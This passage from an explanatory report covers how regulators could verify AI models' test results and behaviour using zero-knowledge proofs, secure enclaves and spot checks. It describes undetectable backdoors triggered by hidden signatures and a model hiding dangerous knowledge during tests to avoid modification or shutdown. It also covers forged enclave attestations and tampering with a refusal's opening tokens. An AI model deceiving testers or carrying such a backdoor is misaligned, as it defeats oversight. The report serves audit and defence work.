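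The engineer could not use FlashProve-Next on the existing internal run, because it needs the server's recording of intermediate numbers and ordinary test logs contain only text. The engineer would have to run the 200 requests again with recording switched on.

### Comparing the systems

The table gives the largest complete test of each system, with Sable's figures for a 4,096-token text unless it states otherwise.

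| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 13 billion | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion per token | 32.5 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Tokens covered | One pass over 2,048 | One next token, or a reply under a looser rule; window of 1,024 | Whole reply, up to 16,384 in total | Random samples of the computation |
| Hardware | One A100 | One H100 and 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 | One RTX 6000D |
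| Time to prove | 803 seconds | 223 seconds for 24 requests | 92.5 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Overhead | – | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times its own server; about 90 times a fast one | – |
| Size of the proof | Under 200 kB | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | – | 17 to 21 seconds | 18.8 seconds | About 10 milliseconds for one type of proof |
| Weights hidden | Yes | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved |
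| Random sampling | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the design |

The figures in the overhead row use different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. FlashProve's figure is the graphics-processor time for a proof divided by the time for the same tokens in vLLM, a widely used serving program that vendors and researchers tune heavily for speed. Sable's figure of 41 to 50 is relative to Solberg's own software for serving the integer model, which is slower than the best floating-point software. Relative to a fast server running an 8-bit floating-point model, Sable's factor for a 4,096-token text is about 90, close to FlashProve's.

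A prover's overhead looks lower when the server it is compared with is slow. Sable's overhead for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17 to 21 times, mainly because Solberg's server generates that model's answers slowly. For reading a 4,096-token prompt alone, the overhead is 41 times.

Companies are unlikely to prove every answer when proving one takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as generating it. Proving just one answer in a hundred would nearly double the number of graphics processors needed to serve all of them. Proving a whistleblower's claim about a few hundred answers would be a modest computing job.

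Proof size should not worry an official either. A 135 MiB proof is awkward for a customer who wants one with every chat message, but it is smaller than many videos. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic curves that zkLLM's commitments depend on, whereas FlashProve and Sable use hash functions, which might stay secure for longer. If a case could last for years, the engineer should prefer a hash-based system or at least timestamp the proof when it is made.

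### How far the proven model departs from the original

All of these systems except FlashProve-Next prove an approximation of the model. On Wikipedia text, FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit original ranked different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. The models differ, so the gap may not be entirely due to the proof systems.

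At such rates, the two versions would disagree about once every 7 to 15 tokens. They may agree for longer in practice, because models predict their own answers better than they predict Wikipedia articles, but an 800-token answer has many points where they could diverge.

Two versions of a model can word their answers differently and still behave similarly. Solberg tested his integer versions of two Qwen3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scored within 1.7 points of the originals on both. He found that part of the loss came from using only 8 bits to store certain numbers in attention, the step that compares tokens. Dividing the available precision differently removed about half of the loss in text prediction for one model and a quarter for the other, without slowing the proof. FlashProve reports no exam results.

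None of these tests measures refusals, so the engineer would still have to compare the two versions on the 200 requests. The comparison takes very little computation compared with the proofs, but it requires access to the original weights.

### How many proofs a commitment can support

FlashProve's commitment hides the weights by mixing in random values, and each batch of proofs uses up some of that protection. One commitment can support at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. The company then has to make a new one, which takes another 39 minutes for Maverick. The new commitment is a different string even if the weights are the same, so any record that ties the old string to a deployed model would need an update. A company could also replace its commitments often to confuse investigators.

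A whistleblower would never come near the limit. But proving requests one at a time uses up a whole batch for each one, so the same commitment supports only 688,127 requests.

Sable's commitment can be used for any number of proofs, because it gives the weights no protection to begin with. A recipient could recover all the weights of a secret model from the 19,000 proofs mentioned earlier, which would cost about $1,200. Even 200 proofs would give the recipient about 0.7% of the encoded weights and some of the numbers that passed through the model. That is far too little to run the model, but an engineer who handed over the proofs could not truthfully say that they revealed nothing about it.

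Song designed FlashProve-Next's commitment to last for any number of proofs without leaking the weights.

### What the engineer's 200 answers would cost

The cost of proving the engineer's test depends on a few assumptions:

- Each request and its answer come to 1,024 tokens, of which the answer makes up 800.
- The models are the ones in the published tests, Qwen2.5-32B for Sable and Maverick for FlashProve.
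- A graphics processor costs $2.50 an hour. Solberg found this price for the RTX PRO 6000, and the calculation uses it for the H100 too.
- Sable needs the full 92.5 seconds for each answer. This is an overestimate, since that time is for texts four times as long.
- FlashProve's policy for whole replies takes as long as its default policy, for which the published times hold.

| | Sable | FlashProve, whole replies | FlashProve, one token per proof |
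|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 200 | 200 | 160,000 |
| Graphics-processor time | 5.1 hours | 34 minutes | About 413 hours |
| Rent | $13 | $1.40 | About $1,030 |
| Total size | 28 GB | 3.8 GB | 3 TB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 63 minutes | 70 minutes | 39 days |

Sable would take 200 × 92.5 = 18,500 seconds. When FlashProve proves whole replies, the 200 requests fill nine batches of up to 226 seconds each. In the last column, each of the 160,000 answer tokens needs its own proof, which comes to 6,667 batches. That column is also an overestimate, because most of the proofs would cover only the beginning of an answer, not its full length.

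Setup adds little time or expense. FlashProve's commitment takes 39 minutes, or about $1.60, and Sable's software takes about 24 minutes to compile on a new machine. Proving that each of FlashProve's 200 replies is complete would take another nine batches, or about $1.40. All these prices are for a rented processor. If the weights were secret, the engineer would have to use the company's own machines, and getting permission to use them would matter much more than the price.

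Sable could be cheaper still if it proved four answers at a time, but the requests in a batch must all have the same length in tokens, and so must the answers. Real test requests rarely have the same length. The official would also have to see every request and answer in the batch, but the official needs all 200 anyway.

A leading developer's model may be much larger than Maverick. If it used ten times as many weights per token, and the time grew in proportion, FlashProve's proofs of whole replies would take nearly six hours and cost about $14. Main memory would be harder to find, because the amount needed would grow from Maverick's 290 gigabytes to almost 3 terabytes. This is only an estimate, since FlashProve's published tests stop at Maverick, but even ten times the estimated cost would be small for a regulator.

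Long answers are a bigger obstacle than large models. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the proof has to cover that reasoning because the answer depends on it. If each of the 200 texts were 16,384 tokens long, Sable would need about 22 hours and $55, but it would leak information about the weights. FlashProve would keep the weights secret, but each text would be 16 times as long as its window.

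## From one proven answer to claims about a whole model

Two hundred proofs of inference show that the model gave 200 particular answers. The engineer's accusation is about a score, 62 out of 200, and what it implies about the model's general behaviour. Cryptography can fairly easily turn proven answers into a proven score. But the score's implications depend mostly on how someone chose the requests and graded the answers, and a proof of inference does not cover either.

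### Combining proofs into a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to make an evaluation attestation for almost any type of model. The developer follows four steps:

1. Convert the model to ONNX, a common file format for models, and then to a circuit. The software produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
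2. Run the model on every test item in the ordinary way and save the inputs and outputs.
3. Make a proof for each item. Every proof contains a hash of the weights, so an answer from a different model would stand out.
4. Package the proofs.

South and colleagues compare three kinds of package, which differ in how much they reveal:

| Package | What the recipient sees | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All the proofs in one folder | Every output, from which anyone can calculate the score | Outsiders could train an imitation model on the outputs |
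| One proof that all the others are valid | Every output | Takes a large extra calculation and hides nothing more |
| One proof of the score alone | The score | Someone has to write the scoring rule as a circuit, and others have to check it |

The folder also lets outsiders look for faults that the test wasn't designed to measure. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. An official would likewise want to read the 62 answers and judge how harmful they are. But the folder is dangerous to pass on if the answers explain how to make a weapon. The engineer could instead prove only the score, commit to the answers in a Merkle tree, and open a random few for an official with the right clearance.

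In 2024 the method worked only for small models. For a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, proving took 0.3 seconds per image. The largest language model in the tests had 250,000 weights, and proving one token took 2,781 seconds and required a proving key of 219 gigabytes. At that speed, proving an 800-token answer would take nearly 26 days on one machine.

Provers have improved since then. FlashProve handles a model with over a million times as many weights, and by the earlier estimate could prove the engineer's 200 replies for under two dollars. Even so, nobody appears to have published a proof of a complete benchmark score for a large language model. Existing work covers parts of this task. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes zk-nlp-scoring, a program that proves that a standard text-comparison score follows from hidden outputs, but not that a particular model produced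 them. In *P⁴Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as logic puzzles, and have model providers prove that they know a solution without revealing it. The proof does not cover how the provider found the solution, so a provider could pass using an ordinary puzzle-solving program.

### Challenging live answers

A test score applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and customers may get a different one. South and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A developer could give a model safety training that makes it less capable, publish the good safety results, and then serve the version without that training. The engineer suspects that something similar happened with the later version.

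The proposed remedy is to let users challenge live answers. The company replies at normal speed and saves the input and output, which adds almost no overhead. If a user challenges an answer, the company must prove that the weights in the attestation produce it. If the company uses an untested version for a tenth of its answers, 44 random challenges have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The company would fail that challenge unless the tested version happened to give the same reply.

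A successful proof shows that the tested model gives this answer to this input, but not that the company's server used that model at the time. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, since the customer got the same answer the tested model gives. The company has to agree to the challenges, so they are more useful to a regulator who can insist on them than to an employee.

### Whether a model can, how often it does, and whether it never does

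One proven answer is enough to show that a model can give dangerous help, as long as the official sees the whole input and the proof covers every token of the answer. The default settings in Song's design would let a prover replace just under half the tokens in a reply and still pass. That is acceptable for catching a company that sends requests to a cheaper model, because the cheaper model gets all the computation wrong. But an accuser could change the first words of a refusal to "Sure, here is how" and let the model continue from there. Song acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output.

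The engineer can estimate how often the model gives dangerous help only if the 200 requests are a fair sample of some larger set. If they are, 62 harmful answers put the model's rate on the whole set at roughly 25% to 38%, with 95% confidence. The published 4 out of 200 gives a range of about 1% to 5%. A larger test would add little because the two ranges are so far apart. Narrowing the engineer's estimate to within one percentage point would take about 8,200 requests.

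These ranges assume that the requests are independent, but test writers often produce many wordings of the same question. If the 200 requests were 20 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treated all wordings of a question alike, the range would widen to roughly 15% to 53%, which is still well above the published figure.

No test can show that a model never gives dangerous help. Even if it refused all 200 requests, it could still give dangerous help up to 1.5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million requests, all refused. Proving those answers would cost about $21,000 by the earlier estimate for FlashProve, an amount a regulator could afford. But the result would apply only to requests like those in the sample. Someone who wants dangerous help will search for unusual wordings that work, and there are far too many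 possible inputs to test them all.

### Choosing the requests

Suppose a model complies with 2% of hazardous requests. An accuser who sends it 10,000 such requests will get about 200 harmful replies. The accuser can give valid proofs that the model produced those 200, leave out the rest, and present the result as a test in which the model complied with every request.

To prevent this, someone has to fix the list of requests before anyone sees the answers, and the accuser must supply a proof for every request on the list, including the refusals. The engineer's 200 requests come from the company's own test, so the company can hardly complain that an accuser picked them. The official needs evidence that the list is the company's, and a hash of it in the test log would be enough.

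If no such list exists, the official can draw 200 requests at random from a large pool, but the accuser must get only one draw. With a model that complies 2% of the time, about one draw in 130 gives ten or more harmful answers, so someone who could try hundreds of draws in private could make the model look two or three times as bad as it is. Reaching 62 harmful answers this way would be practically impossible, because the probability of that result in a fair draw is about 10<sup>−54</sup>.

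Accusers can also be selective about which version of a model they report. A company may keep dozens of internal versions, and a person who tested 30 of them could report only the worst. The official should ask why the accuser tested this version and whether the company ever released it.

South and colleagues point out that a company that knows the test requests in advance could train its model to refuse exactly those, honestly serve that model, and pass every later challenge. Having the company commit to the weights before it learns the requests guards against this. A regulator who wants to reuse a test also has to keep it secret. *TRUCE* (2024) suggests that the owner of a secret test publish a commitment to it and later prove in zero knowledge that the evaluation used the committed test. Alternatively, a secure enclave could simply open the commitment internally and check it.

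### Grading the answers

The 62 is a count of grades, and companies often use a second model to grade thousands of answers. If the official can read the answers and the grading model is public, the official can rerun the grader and needs no proof of the grades. If the answers or the grader must stay secret, every grade needs its own proof of inference. That proof must cover the same text as the proof of the answer, or a dishonest prover could give the grader a different text. The official also has to see the grader's instructions, because the grader would follow even a bad instruction, such as one to mark every long answer as harmful.

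FlashProve's default proof covers one token, which is enough for a grader's verdict, but the grader's input would not fit in FlashProve's window under the earlier estimate. That estimate allowed 1,024 tokens for the request and answer, which fills the window and leaves no room for the grader's instructions. The recipient also sees the text that the proof covers, so the answers would not stay secret. *VRMaaS* (2026) deals with the related problem of verifying scores from reward models, which grade answers during training.

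A proven grade may still be wrong. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that on some tasks, models acting as graders changed their scores when they learned who had written the answers. Its remedy is a protocol in which graders commit to their scores before they find out.

Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the engineer's case. If the model gave only 4 harmful answers, the grader must have misjudged 58 of the 196 harmless ones, or about 30%. An official who read ten of the 62 answers graded harmful, chosen at random, would almost certainly notice the errors. A dispute about whether partial answers count as harmful is more plausible.

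### Tests with hashed answers

Some tests measure dangerous knowledge instead of willingness to help. A public test about biological weapons would normally include the correct answers, so it would also be a guide to the subject. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions with only hashes of the answers. Anyone could then ask a model the questions, hash its answers and count the matches.

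A hashmark takes four steps to make:

1. Several experts write questions and hash their answers, using each question as the salt.
2. An organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. They answer the ones they can and hash those answers too.
3. The organiser throws out questions with too few answers, or whose hashes disagree. In this way, the organiser can check the quality of the test without ever seeing an answer.
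4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The format works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a different spelling gives a different hash. It would not work for the engineer's test, whose answers are free text.

The main weakness is that attackers can guess the answer to a particular question. The salt is public, so it only stops them from preparing one table of hashes for all questions. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow only about one guess per minute on one processor core. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemicals, trying them all would take 69 days on one core, but only 100 minutes on 1,000 cores. An attacker can also use a language model to narrow the search. If the right answer is among the model's 100 most likely suggestions, the attacker can find it in under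 two hours on a single core, even if the model's first suggestion is wrong.

Hashmarks also don't prove who or what answered the questions. A developer who reports 40 matches out of 100 could have left out some of the model's correct answers. A proof of inference could solve this problem, but it would have to include the slow hash or reveal the model's answers. The hash deters guessing because it takes a lot of computation, which would probably make it slow to prove as well.

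### Hidden instructions and models that recognise tests

The engineer's 62 may come from a run without the system prompt, the company's usual hidden instructions, which may tell the model to refuse dangerous questions. The official would then have to decide which score matters. If customers or thieves could remove the prompt, the score without it would matter more.

Song's design includes the hidden prompts in the published commitment, so the company could prove that it used the same secret prompt for the test and for its customers. To make an accusation, the official needs to read the prompt or know from the company's records that it is the usual one.

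The model may also behave differently in a test. Bricman warns that an advanced model might hide its knowledge of a dangerous subject if it inferred that an honest answer would lead developers to modify it or shut it down. Neither hashmarks nor proofs of inference would reveal this, because both concern only the answers the model gave. This makes good safety results less trustworthy than bad ones. A model that recognised the test and was trying to look safe would have refused, so deception might explain the published 4 harmful answers but is unlikely to explain the 62.

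### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Goldwasser and three co-authors, shows that a dishonest developer can make such a rule practically impossible to find by testing. The developer adds a check to the model that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is there, the model gives whatever output the developer wants; otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

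A company could prove millions of refusals from such a model, and every proof would be correct. An outsider with the weights might notice the extra check, but the paper also describes a stronger backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to one family of simpler models, those that learn from randomly generated features. The developer can plant it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while following the prescribed training method on the prescribed data. The results are for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so the stronger backdoor may not carry over to language models.

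An insider who knows the trigger is in a much better position than a tester. The insider could provide strong evidence by proving that the model refused a hazardous request but gave a harmful answer to the same request with the trigger added. The official would have to check that the trigger is a meaningless string and not an ordinary instruction that gets the model to comply.

### Proving which data a model learned from

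Some accusations concern how the company made the model. An employee may believe that the company trained it on data it had promised to exclude, or failed to declare a large training run. Proofs about such claims are much less advanced. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, training is orders of magnitude more complex than answering a question, and proofs of training are still prototypes.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit for small models:

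1. The developer commits to every item in the training data and publishes the commitments.
2. Public random numbers determine the order in which the training uses the items.
3. The developer proves each training step. The proof covers the model's output, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, and the adjustment.
4. The developer publishes a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

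To check for forbidden data, the auditor could ask whether any training item closely resembles a given work. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this kind of copyright check on about 1,000 photographs of flowers, at a cost of $108. The developer cannot leave forbidden items out of the commitment, because the proofs show that training the known starting weights on the committed data alone produced the final weights. A developer could still disguise an item until it no longer counts as similar. The system also does not detect data manipulated to corrupt the model, and it reveals the model's architecture.

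Proving training takes too long to be practical for large models. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds for a network with 3.5 million weights. The similarity check is cheaper, at about ten cents per image, but checking a billion documents at that price would cost $100 million.

An accuser usually wants to show that forbidden data *was* in the training set, which is far easier than showing that it was not. If the company has published a Merkle root of its training data, an employee who has one forbidden document, its salt and the hashes linking it to the root can prove in a fraction of a second that the root covers that document. Without a published root, the employee would have to rely on records such as a signed email or a hash of the list of files.

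The engineer's suspicion about the later version involves fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Proofs of fine-tuning look more manageable. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, proves fine-tuning steps that adjust only a small set of added weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving a step takes about 250 seconds on one A100 processor. If every step took that long, a run of 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours. But the engineer may not need such a proof. If the earlier version gives 4 harmful answers to the 200 requests and the later one gives 62, the official knows that the model got worse, even without knowing what the company did to it.

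### Proving the result of training instead

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows the same reasoning. The system proves how well the finished model predicts certain texts. It proves nothing about the training steps or the data, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The auditor first chooses what to measure, then the company commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the texts only after that, so the company cannot adapt the model to them.

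The usual measure is the loss, which is high when the text surprises the model:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | tokens so far)

If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08, or about 4.16. A model that gave each token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

This could help an auditor look for forbidden training data in two ways. An unusually low loss on one text suggests that the model has memorised it, but the text may just be easy to predict, or other websites may quote it. A high loss doesn't show that the company left the text out, since models forget most of what they see once. The auditor could also measure the average loss on new texts about a whole subject. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered the average loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to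 0.99. If a company says it removed all virology papers from its data, a surprisingly low loss on new virology papers would be a reason to question that claim.

The same method could test refusals without revealing any dangerous text. The auditor could pair each of the 200 requests with a standard refusal and ask the company to prove the probability the model assigns to that refusal. But models can refuse in many ways, so a low probability would not show that the model complies.

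Liang and colleagues report proving times, for a text of 512 tokens, of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the separate operations on artificial numbers and added up the times, so the figures don't come from complete proofs about real models. They also caution that a certificate covers one stated property on the chosen texts and is not a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

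### A proposal for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to verify the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of proving training with existing methods at about 500,000 times the computation. The proposal avoids most of this by having the company commit to everything and prove only random samples:

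- Before training, the company publishes a hash that commits it to the procedure, the data and the starting weights. An auditor picks some data at random, and the company proves that it ran one training step on them as declared.
- During training, the company publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables, installed by the auditor, independently hash the messages between machines.
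- The auditor then picks steps to check, and the company proves that randomly chosen numbers in them follow from the declared procedure. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, a check of 4,605 of them will miss this with a probability of only about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

The company can also commit to limits in advance, such as a maximum amount of computation. Each proof then adds to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

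Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the processors would have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues had reported doing this in zero knowledge for a model with 3.5 million weights, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has done it for even a million. The earlier work used fixed-point numbers, while the new proposal requires the floating-point arithmetic that the processors use.

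To check for forbidden data, the auditor would run a public classifier on a random sample of the committed dataset. This can show that at most a small share of the data is forbidden, but it would probably miss dangerous documents if they were rare. A sample of 4,605 from a billion documents has less than a 0.5% chance of including any of 1,000 forbidden ones. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or runs spread over several data centres. If the company weakened the engineer's model through reinforcement learning after the first phase, these proofs would not cover that change.

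None of these systems can directly reveal an undeclared run. ZkAudit and the June proposal produce proofs only about training that the company has committed to, and network devices record nothing in buildings where they aren't installed. A law requiring a proof of training for every released model could help, because a model from a secret run would have no valid proof, but it would not cover models that the company uses only internally. zkLLMPoT might show that a model is better at some subject than its declared training would explain, but only after an auditor has found the model and the company has agreed to commit to it. An employee who knows of a secret run could help an official more by saying where the machines are, so that an inspector can visit them.

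## Secure hardware and spot checks as cheaper alternatives

An official can get much of the assurance of a zero-knowledge proof with far less computation. A secure enclave can run the test and sign the result, but the official then has to trust the chip instead of relying on a mathematical proof. Alternatively, the developer can record its calculation and let the official check a few random pieces, though this may miss small changes.

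### How an enclave signs a test result

An enclave works like a sealed computer inside an ordinary one. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it or interfere with the program. The chip also holds a signing key that it never releases, and uses it to convince people elsewhere that a certain program ran inside the enclave. This is called remote attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a test procedure around it:

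1. *Measure the program.* When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The software creates a fresh encryption key, and the chip signs the hashes together with the public half of that key.
2. *Check the measurement.* The developer and the auditor compare the hashes with those of a published program that both can inspect, and check the chip's signature.
3. *Load the model and the test.* The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring code.
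4. *Run the test.* The enclave runs the scoring code in a closed-off area, where it cannot tamper with the rest of the program, and obtains a single score.
5. *Sign the result.* The chip signs the score together with hashes of the weights, questions and code, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

An enclave would let the engineer avoid two problems of zero-knowledge proofs. It can compute the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the weights file, so its signed result can identify the same file as the internal test log. With enough memory, it can also run the original floating-point model, which avoids disputes about an integer copy. If it needs a smaller version, it can quantise the weights itself and sign the hashes of both versions.

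The same design can also sign the answers a model gives to customers. Each signed reply identifies the model and includes the question, the answer and the model's test score. A customer who received a dangerous answer could give the signed reply to a regulator as evidence that the test failed to detect a problem.

### What an enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on a graphics processor. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor. Most of the difference came from the lack of a graphics processor, and the enclave itself only about doubled the price. The team expected an enclave with a graphics processor to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

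The overhead of secure enclaves has since fallen much further. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight graphics processors. Enclave protection slowed ordinary text generation by 6.7%, and by about 33% when the auditors also recorded the model's internal activity. The graphics processors work at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but their link to the main processor is encrypted, and the recording tool makes the two exchange many more messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, but even the 33% slowdown they report is far smaller than FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times.

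### Tests in which neither side sees the other's files

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined ran an enclave test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the test used GPT-2, an open model, in place of Anthropic's own, and took its questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test of a proprietary model in August 2026. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from the previous year, with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own prompts, designed to draw out harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators could not see the weights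 and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. So an official could repeat the engineer's test with new requests without revealing them to the company. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026) states that the enclave ran in Google's own cloud. The company under test therefore controlled the building that housed the machine. This matters because researchers had by then shown that several widely used enclaves could not resist an attacker with physical access.

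### Stealing the signing key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. The device's off-the-shelf parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), explains that an attacker can use these repetitions to build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to real ones. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

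Anyone who has an attestation key can sign a false statement about what an enclave ran. The researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum analysis, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protected graphics processors, because an attacker can run AI software without protection and still pass the attestation check. A company could use such a key to sign a score of 4 out of 200 without running the test, and a dishonest accuser could use one to sign a score of 62.

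SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, because both regard such physical attacks as outside what their enclaves are meant to prevent. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on servers with older memory. According to the forum analysis, Intel cannot repair the memory encryption with a software update.

An official can reduce the risk by using a machine in a guarded building that neither the company nor the accuser controls. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on enclaves from several vendors. A forger would then have to break all of them, although breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights. Even without these precautions, an enclave's signature offers some protection against a dishonest company, because forging it takes planning and equipment and would be much harder to explain as a mistake than leaving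 a bad result out of a report.

### Checking random pieces of a calculation

Spot checks need no special chip. The provider saves every intermediate number while the model runs and commits to them all with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks some of the numbers at random. The provider opens those numbers and the ones they depend on, and the verifier recalculates the chosen numbers from the others. The verifier must pick after the provider commits, because a provider who knew the picks in advance could get those numbers right and fake the rest.

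If a fraction *f* of the recorded numbers is false, one random check misses the false numbers with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Share of numbers that are false | Chance that 100 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 10<sup>−30</sup> | 7 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 44 |
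| 1% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4,603 |
| One number in 50 million | 99.9998% | Nearly all 50 million |

Like the random samples in Song's system, a few checks will catch a provider who substitutes a cheaper model but will probably miss a small, targeted change. For example, the provider can run the right model but change one number near the end so that "Sure" scores higher than "No". If the provider calculates everything after that correctly, only one recorded number doesn't follow from the others.

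Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, choose more carefully where to check. They found that related models differ little in their early layers, where purely random checks would mostly be wasted. Their verifier picks a number at random from the model's output and recalculates it from the numbers and weights that feed into it. It then picks one of those numbers at random, recalculates it the same way, and continues until it reaches the model's input.

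They compared this method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

| | Path check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's main work | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds to prove |
| Time to check | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Weights hidden | No | Yes |

The path check is so fast because it gives a much weaker guarantee. Like full proofs, it assumes that someone has published a correct commitment to the weights. It also assumes that models which behave differently produce clearly different internal numbers. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts and found a measurable difference in every block of layers, largest in the last block.

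Third, the formal guarantee covers only a cheater who runs a different model and honestly records its numbers. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records, and none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks, but a cleverer attack might. They leave open how to stop every kind of cheating with a language model.

A change to a single number is hard to find. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the changed number, so a 95% chance takes about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the whole model at two bytes per weight. Path checks are therefore useful for catching a company that secretly serves a different model, but they are poor evidence that a model gave one particular answer.

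The proofs also reveal some of the weights. With one path for each of the engineer's 200 answers, they could expose up to about 4% of Llama-2-7B's weights. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge to hide the weights but have not built it.

### Spot checks while a model serves customers

CommitLLM, by Carrone, Kingston and colleagues, is meant for open models, where revealing weights does no harm. The provider serves answers on its usual graphics processors and keeps a record that customers can audit later. Recording adds 12 to 14% to the provider's work. For Llama-3.1-70B, a routine audit takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. At that rate, an official could check the engineer's 200 answers, at 800 tokens each, in about three and a half minutes.

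A provider may also try to cheat by answering customers with an untested model while running the tested one alongside to produce convincing records. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, considers this strategy. In Liu's scheme, the provider commits to a summary of the model's internal activity before the verifier chooses what to open. The scheme rejected all 17 substitutes in tests on models with up to 9 billion weights, but it cannot rule out a provider who runs both models. Producing the records takes about 97% as long as honest service, so running both saves no money. This would deter a company that wanted to cut costs, but a company with another reason to serve an untested model might accept the expense.

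### Fingerprints of a model's activity

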